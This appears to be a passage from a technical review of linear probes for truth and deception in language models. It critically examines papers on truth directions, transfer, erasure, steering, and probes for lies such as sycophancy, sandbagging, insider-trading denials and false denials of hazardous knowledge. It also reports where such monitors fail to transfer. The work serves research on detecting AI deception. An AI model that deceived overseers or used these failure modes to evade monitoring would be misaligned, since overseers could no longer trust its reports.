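Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured a case like this in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. On negated facts, the affirmative direction usually scored false statements above true ones (AUROC 0.08), but the sum of the two directions, which is a general truth direction, reached an AUROC of 0.95. Vicidomini also took pairs of sentences that differed in truth, mixed affirmative and negated pairs together, and computed the direction along which the differences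 within pairs were largest. This direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.16 with the general one. A method can therefore miss a general direction that exists and works well.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also argues against studies that treat poor transfer as evidence of separate notions of truth. It proposes that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one.

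### One direction for domains with nothing in common

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer that two domains share a representation of truth because one direction works in both. Suppose the difference between true and false is (1, 0) in one domain and (0, 1) in another. The domains share nothing, but the direction (1, 1) separates true from false in both because it adds two unrelated detectors together. Along the sum of any two differences of equal length, true statements score higher on average than false ones in both domains, unless the differences are exact opposites. Vicidomini's 0.95 for negated statements therefore shows mainly that the statements cluster tightly around their averages.

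With more domains, the trick still works as long as there are enough dimensions. For $k$ domains with differences $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$, a direction $w$ that separates every pair of averages equally well has to satisfy

$$w^\top \delta_i = 1 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

These are $k$ equations with one unknown for each dimension of the activation. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so ten domains give only ten equations in 8,192 unknowns. A solution exists whenever none of the differences is a linear combination of the others, which is almost always true of ten vectors in so large a space.

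Separating averages is easier than separating individual statements, but one direction can do both even when the differences between true and false averages are perpendicular across domains. Suppose that there are ten such domains, that the true and false averages lie 10 standard deviations apart in each, and that the spread is the same in every direction. Along the sum of the ten differences, the gap in each domain shrinks to $10/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, this gap gives an AUROC of about 0.99 for individual statements.

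High scores on the domains in the training set are therefore weak evidence of a common concept. A domain left out of training is a much better test. If the domains share nothing, a probe trained on ten of them should perform at chance on an eleventh. If each difference is a common part plus a specific part, averaging over more domains cancels more of the specific parts. Take a common part of length 1 and specific parts of length 3, all perpendicular. The averaged direction then separates true from false in a new domain by

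$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/k}},$$

which is 0.32 after training on one domain, 0.63 after six and 0.90 after 40. A common part should thus reveal itself through transfer that improves with the number of domains, even if the number of examples per domain stays small.

### Forty-one datasets for training, eight for testing

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether a probe transfers to tasks it was not trained on. They collected 49 datasets of right and wrong answers, covering 17 tasks. They trained the probe on the 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested it on the eight datasets from the other three: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. They tuned the probe's settings only on the training tasks.

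A logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA alone reached 82% accuracy on new TruthfulQA examples but 54% on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on all 41 datasets raised accuracy on the test datasets to 69%. The table compares such probes with two simpler methods: asking the model whether the answer is correct, and measuring the probability the model assigns to the answer.

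| Method | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 2 13B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.8 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| Probe, logistic regression | 69.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Probe, difference in means | 70.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |

Accuracy generally rose as the team added training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if the domains have a common part and the specific parts average out. It is the best evidence so far for a truth direction that covers more than simple statements.

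The common part is modest in size. In Llama 2 7B, the difference-in-means probe's accuracy ranged from 59% on Natural Questions to 83% on science questions. When the training data also included examples from the test datasets, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 69% to 79%, so much of what it can use in a dataset is specific to that dataset. In Llama 2 13B, the better probe was about one percentage point more accurate than asking the model directly. The probe's advantage was large in Mistral 7B, partly because that model is a base model and is poor at answering questions about correctness.

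There are other reasons to be cautious about Liu and colleagues' result. They probed the joined outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer) from many layers, rather than the residual stream at one layer. Probes on the residual stream did at least 3 points worse. GPT-4 also wrote many of the wrong answers, including some in the test tasks, so part of the transfer could come from features of machine-written errors. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing activations along their direction changes what the model does.

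#### Six tasks for training, one for testing

This result seems to conflict with that of Azizian and colleagues, whose probes did poorly on a seventh task after training on the other six. Six tasks may be too few, by the arithmetic above. Azizian and colleagues also used different training data, the model's own mistakes.

They did find that a probe trained on all seven tasks performed only slightly worse than seven separate probes, and that adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well as training on all the tasks together. They take the second result as evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But directions that point partly the same way reinforce each other when added. If all seven were identical, adding them would not hurt performance. The result therefore rules out strong conflict between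 the probes but leaves open whether they have anything in common.

In another experiment, Azizian and colleagues built the best probe they could for each task by combining the other six tasks' directions. It did worse than the task's own probe, and they conclude that the task's direction lies outside the space that the other six span. They are probably right, but that space could still contain a general direction. If each task's direction has a common part and a task-specific part, the other six directions can approximate the common part fairly well but contain none of the seventh task's specific part. The combined probe would then do worse than the task's own probe even though a general direction exists.

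### Truth and lying in ten datasets

Ying and colleagues assembled a wider range of material, with ten datasets. Five cover basic types of truth, and the other five concern lying. They generated four of the truth datasets with Gemini 3 Pro, about 1,200 statements each, and filtered them by hand. They took the fifth, on ethics, from an existing collection.

| Dataset | Honest or true example | Deceptive or false example |
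|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Correct verdict on whether an act is wrong | Incorrect verdict |
| Sycophantic lying | Agrees with a user who holds the model's original answer | Drops its original answer to agree with a user |
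| Expectation-inverted lying | False statement, after a request to play a dishonest person | True statement, after the same request |
| Three earlier benchmarks | Honest reply | Deceptive reply about insider trading, deliberate underperformance or in a role-play |

For the sycophancy data, the team first asked the model exam questions in science, mathematics and medicine, then repeated them with an invented biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. The model agrees with the user in both classes, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreement.

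The main experiments used logistic regression on Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33, with activations averaged over the reply. Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four and to some of the earlier benchmarks. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, the truth-type probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying ranked the basic truth types backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

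Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all ten datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. They conclude that a domain-general truth direction exists and that the separate probes had failed to recover it.

The joint probe shows that one direction can separate the classes in all ten datasets, but this is weak evidence that the datasets have something in common. The team tested the probe on held-out examples from the same datasets it was trained on, so a combination of ten unrelated directions could have done just as well. Liu and colleagues' test on unseen tasks is better evidence, though it included no deliberate lies.

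The expectation-inverted data also make it doubtful that the joint direction represents truth. In that dataset, true statements are labeled "lie". A direction that tracked literal truth would rank the statements opposite to their labels, but the joint probe's ranking matches the labels. The probe may track whether a statement is what the user asked for, which would also fit the basic truth types, where the user asks for a fact. Or it may have fit one dataset with reversed labels only because it had enough capacity to do so.

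The failure on sycophancy is also hard to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to suit the user only 8.5% of the time, and more often when its original answer was uncertain. Some of these changes may not be lies. Disagreement from a user who is a physics professor might change which answer the model represents as true, and a truth probe should not then flag the new answer as false. Keeping only confident answers, or only correct ones, to exclude such cases gave similar results. But the model's confidence before the user disagrees does not show what it represents as true afterwards. The exam questions are also harder than the basic statements, and the two classes of reply differ only in the letter of the answer, so difficulty and format may contribute to the failure.

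### What the covariance-weighted cosine measures

Ordinary cosines did not explain these results well. Many pairs of probes had a cosine near zero whether or not they transferred. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance matrix of the test data, $\Sigma$, which records how much the activations vary along each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

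The Mahalanobis cosine similarity compares two probes after weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But the second dimension hardly varies, so the probes give nearly identical scores, and their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995. Variance in real activations is similarly uneven. The team estimates that their data effectively occupy fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions.

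The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC across pairs of datasets ($R^2 = 0.98$), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. This undermines the argument, used by Azizian and colleagues, that probes with a low ordinary cosine must rely on different information.

The result explains less about transfer than it appears to. The expression $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$ is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the weighted cosine is just the correlation between those scores. The second probe comes from the test domain and is nearly perfect there. The finding therefore means only that a probe does well in a domain when its scores agree with those of another probe that does well there.

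Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out why the relationship is so nearly a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally large, the scores are bell-shaped and the best possible probe separates the classes widely, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}},$$

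where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Both quantities level off as $s$ grows, at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives almost a line with a slope of $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$.

| Gap $s$ | Weighted cosine | AUROC | AUROC predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
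| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The relationship held in three models, at four layers of the largest, and on tasks unrelated to truth, including gender classification, with an $R^2$ above 0.93 throughout. On general language benchmarks, the ordinary cosine's $R^2$ fell to 0.06. Since the relationship applies to any set of classification tasks, it is not evidence that truth in particular has a common representation. It also works poorly when the reference probe is a difference in means ($R^2 = 0.79$). Using it requires labelled examples from the target domain, so it cannot be used to predict whether a probe will detect a kind of lie for which no examples have been collected.

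The same data suggest that a joint probe could succeed by adding up ten unrelated directions. In every task, the best direction separated the classes by more than 20 standard deviations. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from the data used to fit the probes, but even half that separation would be enough for the combined direction to work.

### Erasing directions

Ying and colleagues looked for directions at particular levels of generality by removing some information about truth and examining what remained. The first of their two experiments used Stratified INLP, their version of iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction from the activations before training the next. They trained probes first on all domains, then on groups of similar domains, and finally on single domains.

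The first direction trained on all domains had accuracies from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. The next four, each perpendicular to those before it, also did well across domains. After the team removed the shared directions, most directions trained on a single domain were accurate in that domain and close to chance in the others. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the shared directions removed, with 14 in the main description and 21 in the detailed results.

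The single-domain directions are the more convincing part. They show that a model can hold information about truth in one domain that is useless in the others, even when ordinary probes transfer between them almost perfectly. Good transfer therefore does not establish that two domains have the same representation.

Finding five perpendicular general directions does not show that the model has five general truth features, because removing a logistic regression direction often leaves part of the class difference behind. Suppose true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), and the probe's weights are (1, −1) because the second number helps cancel noise. Removing that direction changes the averages to (2, 2) and (1, 1), which a second probe can still separate. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not ideal for erasing a concept, and chose it because it yields several accurate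 directions.

The second experiment used LEACE, a method that changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can predict the erased label better than a constant guess. The team erased one basic truth type at a time and retrained the probes. Accuracy on the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types still worked almost perfectly in their own domains. Some of these probes also still transferred to several other domains, but others failed on domains they had transferred to before.

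The experiment rules out a single general direction that carries all the information about truth, because erasing that information for one type should then have erased it for every type. A general direction could still exist alongside others. In the three-number example, removing the first domain's difference (1, 3, 0) changes the second's from (1, −1, 3) only to (1.2, −0.4, 3), so the second domain remains easy to separate even though the two shared a direction.

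The uneven transfer supports the idea that some directions are shared by only some domains. Ying and colleagues tried to make this precise with a model that divides the space into parts, each used by a particular set of domains, and estimates how large each part must be to reproduce the AUROC scores. The largest parts were used by sets of three to six domains. They regard this as mathematical validation, which is too strong because the model assumes that AUROC is a sum of contributions from the shared parts. It also applies the same penalty to a part used by six domains as to a part used by one, so it favours sharing even before it is fitted to the scores.

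### Base models, chat models and sycophancy

Ying and colleagues also asked whether chat training causes the separation between sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood. They trained probes on the four types of truth other than ethics and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base model to 0.62 in the chat model for Llama 70B, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for Llama 8B. Even the best base-model probes were too weak to detect sycophancy reliably, but the drop was consistent across three sizes of Llama.

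In two Qwen2.5 models, a similar drop appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights than in the main experiments. The apparent distance between two kinds of truth therefore depends partly on how one fits the probe. The team suggests that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. No experiment tests this, and moving the directions closer together might not change how often the model gives in to users.

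Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes the separation. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. In six models, the difference-in-means directions for the two tasks had cosines between 0.44 and 0.73. Pandey argues that Ying and colleagues' probes overfitted to details of each task, which obscured the common component.

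The cosines are less striking than they seem, because they could reach 0.30 to 0.50, depending on the model, even when Pandey shuffled the labels. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, and arbitrary differences tend to line up with them. Llama 3.1 8B's cosine of 0.44 was only 0.06 above the 95th percentile of its shuffled cosines. The overfitting argument also has a problem, since the transfer figures come from logistic regression on the whole residual stream, the kind of probe that Pandey blames for the earlier failure.

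A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things. In Pandey's prompts, the user states a right or wrong answer and asks whether it is correct, and the probe reads activations before the model replies. Pandey labels each prompt by whether the user is wrong, regardless of the model's reply. Ying and colleagues label each reply by whether it departs from the model's earlier answer. Pandey's result suggests that models represent a user's error much like a false statement, but it does not show that a truth probe can detect whether the model will go along with the error.

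Pandey's main evidence concerns attention heads rather than directions. Between 40% and 87% of the heads that responded most to sycophancy prompts were also among those that responded most to false statements. But when the model agreed or disagreed with opinions that have no right answer, heads shared by both groups wrote along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. A model can use the same heads for two tasks without using the same direction.

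### Steering along general and specific directions

To find out whether a model uses the general direction, Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

before and after steering at layer 15. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The domain-specific direction for sycophancy lowered it even more.

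These effects are very small. A rise of 0.05 increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and a fall of 0.07 reduces them by about 7%. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and negligible where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence but did not correct its mistakes. The experiment covers only one model, layer, steering strength and kind of question. Most of the specific directions came from factual datasets, which gave them an advantage on a factual test.

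Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones, and that the model uses only the domain-specific ones. The general direction would then resemble the direction (1, 1) in the two-number example, which a probe can read even though nothing in the model computes it. Such a direction could still be useful for monitoring.

The steering results fit this explanation only loosely. The team extracted the specific directions after removing the general ones, so the specific directions are perpendicular to the general direction, and no sum of them can reproduce it. The general direction would have to be a sum of the domains' original directions, before the removal. For small changes, the effects of adding several vectors should roughly add up, so a sum of mostly helpful directions should help. The general direction could do harm if sycophancy has a large weight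 in it, which Ying and colleagues consider likely, or because it comes from logistic regression, which can give poor directions for steering. Repeating the experiment with difference-in-means directions, and with sycophancy left out of the joint training, would help separate these possibilities.

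## Testing deception probes on new kinds of lie

A truth probe does not necessarily detect lies. A model that has learned a wrong date gives a false answer without lying, and probes trained on simple truths barely detect sycophantic lying. Some researchers therefore train probes on deception itself. They usually instruct a model to deceive, because such lies are easy to collect. How useful these probes are depends on whether they also detect other kinds of lie, such as a model's denial that it traded on inside information.

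### Training on instruction pairs

Deception probes are usually trained on instruction pairs, in which the same statement follows an instruction to be honest in one version and to be deceptive in the other. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs from 306 true facts. In each pair, one system prompt describes the model as an honest AI assistant and the other as a deceptive one. The user then asks for a fact, and the researchers supply the same reply in both versions, such as one that begins "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe learns to tell which system prompt came before the reply from the activations on the reply's words. The researchers excluded the activations on the prompt itself because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would make the task trivial.

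Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words of each fact, such as that Pluto became a dwarf planet in 2006, so that the reply could still end truthfully or deceptively. They reason that once the sentence has ended truthfully, the model has failed to follow the instruction to deceive, and activations on the last words might reflect that failure instead of a coming lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the last five tokens, so that a sentence about the blue whale stops before the word "largest". It gives a weaker reason, which is that the cut keeps the probe from detecting whether the statement is literally true. The honest and deceptive versions contain the same true statement, so its truth could not separate them anyway.

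The aim is to find a direction for the intention to deceive. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which also trained a probe on 306 pairs, interprets the difference between the two classes as the model's "intent" to continue truthfully or deceptively. But these pairs do not distinguish an intention to deceive from the effect of having read a deceptive instruction.

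Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, came closer to separating them by using replies the models generated themselves. Four Gemma 3 models answered 1,000 factual questions, once when told to be honest and once when told to answer falsely. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the supposedly false replies still contained the right answer and so counted as failed lies. The probe did about equally well on successful and failed lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.999 in the 4B model and 1.000 and 0.998 in the 27B model. The check for success was crude because it looked only for the exact wording of the reference answer. For example, it counted a reply that correctly named World War II as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". Such errors are unlikely to explain scores this close to perfect in both groups.

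This probe therefore does not detect false answers. Kumar thinks it more likely detects the deceptive prompt, though it could instead detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. A probe for intention could warn an overseer about an unsuccessful attempt to deceive, but a probe for the prompt would be useless against a model that lies without being told to.

### From simple facts to strategic lies

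The best-known evidence that instruction pairs are enough comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained a logistic regression probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on much more elaborate lies. In one test, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information and must decide whether to admit it. Another involves sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on such datasets but sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

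If a probe trained on facts about planets could also detect deception about insider trading, that would be strong evidence for a general deception direction. Later teams have mostly had less success with other models, layers and instructions. Using the same instructions as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.518 on sandbagging with their probe for Gemma 2 9B.

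Bajwa and Poesio tested their probes for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of role-played lies. The first, AI Liar, has 27 scenarios in which the question and answer stay the same but the facts in the system prompt make the answer honest or deceptive. The training pairs also place identical answers in different contexts. The best probe on this set scored 0.992. The second set has 371 scenarios in which the prompt stays the same and the answer changes. The best probe on this set scored 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original probe in the 70B model. A probe that responds mainly to the context would do well on AI Liar and poorly on the second set.

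Bajwa and Poesio attribute the drop from 0.964 to 0.706 mostly to their smaller model. The one direct measurement they cite suggests that size has a much smaller effect, since the AUROC of a probe for high-stakes conversations rose only from 0.887 in an 8B model to 0.916 in a 70B one. The wording of the instructions also differed. The original instructions asked the model to pretend to be an honest or dishonest person making statements about the world.

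Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, also used Llama 3.3 70B, so model size cannot explain any difference from the original result. They trained a probe on instruction pairs at layer 40 and tested it on lies that the model had generated itself. The probe scored 0.971 on a collection of the model's answers from the UK AI Security Institute. It averaged 0.778 on the five datasets they used from Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors, and scored below 0.5 on insider trading. This does not directly contradict the original result, which came from layer 22 and may have used different insider-trading replies, but it shows that using a large model does not guarantee transfer, even to a kind of lie that an earlier probe had detected.

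A probe's performance can depend heavily on the layer it reads. One Liars' Bench dataset contains false denials of hazardous knowledge, in which the model claims not to know an answer that it has given correctly elsewhere. Al Zami and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.109 on these lies at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Even at layer 40, it detected none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. The probe usually scored the lies higher than honest answers in the same dataset, but too many ordinary replies scored as high or higher.

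#### Transfer in four sizes of Gemma

Kumar measured transfer among three datasets: the instructed answers to factual questions, role-played lies, and examples from MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on new examples from its own dataset. The table shows each probe's AUROC on the other two datasets.

| Training data | Test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
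|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answers | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed answers | MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructed answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Instructed answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

How well a probe transfers between kinds of lie can depend on which kind it was trained on. In the 4B model, a probe trained on role-play detected instructed lies fairly well, but one trained on instructed lies performed close to chance on role-play. This may be because role-play varies more, so a probe trained on it relies less on any one feature, but Kumar did not test this.

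The table offers little support for Kumar's conclusion that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. The average of the six scores rises from 0.53 in the 1B model to 0.58 in the 12B, then falls to 0.42 in the 27B. Inverted scores such as 0.147 also don't suggest unrelated representations, which would give AUROCs near 0.5.

Each probe in the table reads the layer that worked best on its own training data, so some failures might come from using the wrong layer. Kumar checked this in the two larger models by retraining each probe at the layer that was best for the test data, and found no average improvement. However, the check's baseline transfer scores average 0.711 and 0.602, while the table's scores for the same models average 0.575 and 0.418. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the check is weak evidence that the choice of layer does not matter.

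### Fitting the training data to the lie

If one probe cannot detect every kind of lie, a team could train a separate probe for each kind it expects. Natarajan and colleagues first asked which training choices matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts in the replies, the layer and the tokens they averaged over. They then estimated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

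| Choice | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Facts in the replies | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The wording of the instruction clearly matters, but these percentages also depend on which options the team tried. They compared only three layers in Gemma (20, 25 and 31) but dozens of instruction pairs. Some pairs reworded the default, while others described specific tactics such as bluffing or inventing evidence. The scores came from 150 replies in three datasets. If the team had tested a wider range of layers, the choice of layer could have accounted for a larger share, as the jump from 0.109 to 0.936 in Al Zami and colleagues' experiment suggests.

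Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect intent rather than content, because changing the instruction had a large effect and changing the facts had a small one. But the two classes differ only in the instruction, so the method would produce this pattern even if the probes detected only the instruction.

#### Three averages

The team next wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment, forgery and lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of replies that Gemma had generated. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the probe that had done best on the validation replies averaged 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 probes for each dataset gave an average of 0.797.

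| Dataset | Default probe | Best probe for the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The figure of 0.797 is an upper bound on what an overseer could achieve by choosing among these probes. The team picked each top-scoring probe using the test data, which required knowing which replies were lies. An overseer would have to choose beforehand, without that knowledge, and would sometimes choose a worse probe.

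Choosing the probe with the highest score also tends to overstate the gain, because that score is partly luck. The sandbagging dataset has 74 honest and 127 deceptive replies, so an AUROC of about 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.07 too high on average. The inflation is smaller when probes rank replies similarly, as many of these did. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain of 0.139 on sandbagging, but it could explain many of the smaller gains.

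The team chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% for a random choice, so the probes differ in ways that persist across replies in the same dataset. Choosing a probe for a dataset with no labels remains a problem.

To test such a choice, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe intended for each dataset ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance, and beat the default probe in 12. Their conclusion that the upper bound is achievable when one knows the kind of lie in advance is too optimistic, because the test data came from instructions to deceive in the same 16 ways as the training data, with different wording. Someone monitoring for sandbagging would have to guess which of the 16 instructions resembles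 it.

The 16 kinds of lie also overlap. On the evaluation replies, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. The probes formed four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeit evidence. This suggests that instructed lies do differ from one another, but that there are fewer than 16 distinct kinds.

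Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie, which could explain the probe's score of 0.374 on known facts. In one example, a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, but the model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the reply as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not.

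#### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

Choosing training lies by type is another way to fit a probe to its target. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1 24B using fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of the three. The examples came from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and dishonest replies to the same context. They compared these probes with one trained without DolusChat, testing each on four Liars' Bench datasets at two depths in the model.

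| Test data | Best training data, 20% depth | Best training data, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Concealing the user's gender | No DolusChat data | No DolusChat data |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | Fabrication | Omission |
| False denials of hazardous knowledge | Omission | Omission |

Moustafa and colleagues expected fabrications to be the easiest lies to detect, but found no order that held across datasets or depths. The study has no significance tests, so small differences between the probes may be noise, even where a match seems natural, as between omission and denied knowledge, which both involve withholding something. The mixture of lie types was never best, whereas the truth probes of Liu and colleagues improved as the team added tasks. Three types of lie from one source may be too few and too alike for their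 particular features to average out.

Probes trained on DolusChat fabrications had an AUROC of about 0.14 on false denials of hazardous knowledge at both depths. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents plain fabrications and these denials in opposite ways. But Al Zami and colleagues' probe also ranked the denials backwards at layer 20 of Llama and ranked them well at layer 40, so an inverted score need not mean that the model always represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. In Mistral, the inversion persisted at the deeper layer, so using an early layer can't be the only cause. The training data or the wording of the denials may also contribute.

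### Whether the information is there

When a probe fails on a new kind of lie, the cause is probably that it uses the wrong direction, rather than that the activations contain no linear information about the lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test dataset, and it scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of ten cases. These scores show that a linear probe can separate the replies, though it may do so using shortcuts specific to each dataset.

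In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe trained on one kind of lie already contains a part that would work on others. They trained probes on role-played lies in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three datasets: one in which the model reports on an insider trade, one in which it answers a direct question about the trade, and one involving sandbagging.

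They first expressed the activations in terms of the top 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along each. A search then started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the probe's AUROC on the test dataset. They used labels from the test dataset only to choose components, and the probe's weights always came from the role-played lies. They then scored the resulting probe on replies left out of the search.

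| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search chose 15 components on average for insider-trading reports, 14 for sandbagging, and 8 for the direct question, where the ordinary probe already reached 0.874. With so few components, a probe trained on role-play nearly matched one trained on the test dataset. Using the same number of components, but picking those with the most variation, worked much worse on the two harder datasets.

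Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists. The search had a great deal of freedom to find one, however. Suppose that the average deceptive reply minus the average honest one is (2, 1) in the training data and (−3, 2) in the test data. A difference-in-means probe with both numbers scores the test lies lower than honest replies, because

$$2 \cdot (-3) + 1 \cdot 2 = -4.$$

If the search drops the first number, the probe scores the lies 2 points higher. Even if two datasets were unrelated, the signs would agree for about half of 100 components, and the search could pick the most useful of those. Testing on held-out replies guards against chance patterns in a sample of replies, but not against chance agreement between datasets.

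No component was chosen for all three test datasets. Five were chosen for two of them, while random selections of the same sizes would share about four. These results give little reason to think that the three datasets share one transferable subspace. They do not rule out a common representation, because several components can carry overlapping information and the search may select only one of them.

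#### Choosing components without labels

The more useful experiment replaced the test labels with a language model's judgment. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the role-played replies at the two extremes, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Nineteen components received the highest rating it gave, a 6, in two runs. According to its descriptions, one of them contrasted denial and deflection with giving details, and another detected defensive hedging typical of public relations.

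A probe restricted to these 19 components reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the one built with test labels. On sandbagging it reached 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. This probe did better than one using the 19 components with the most variation and one using the other 81 components.

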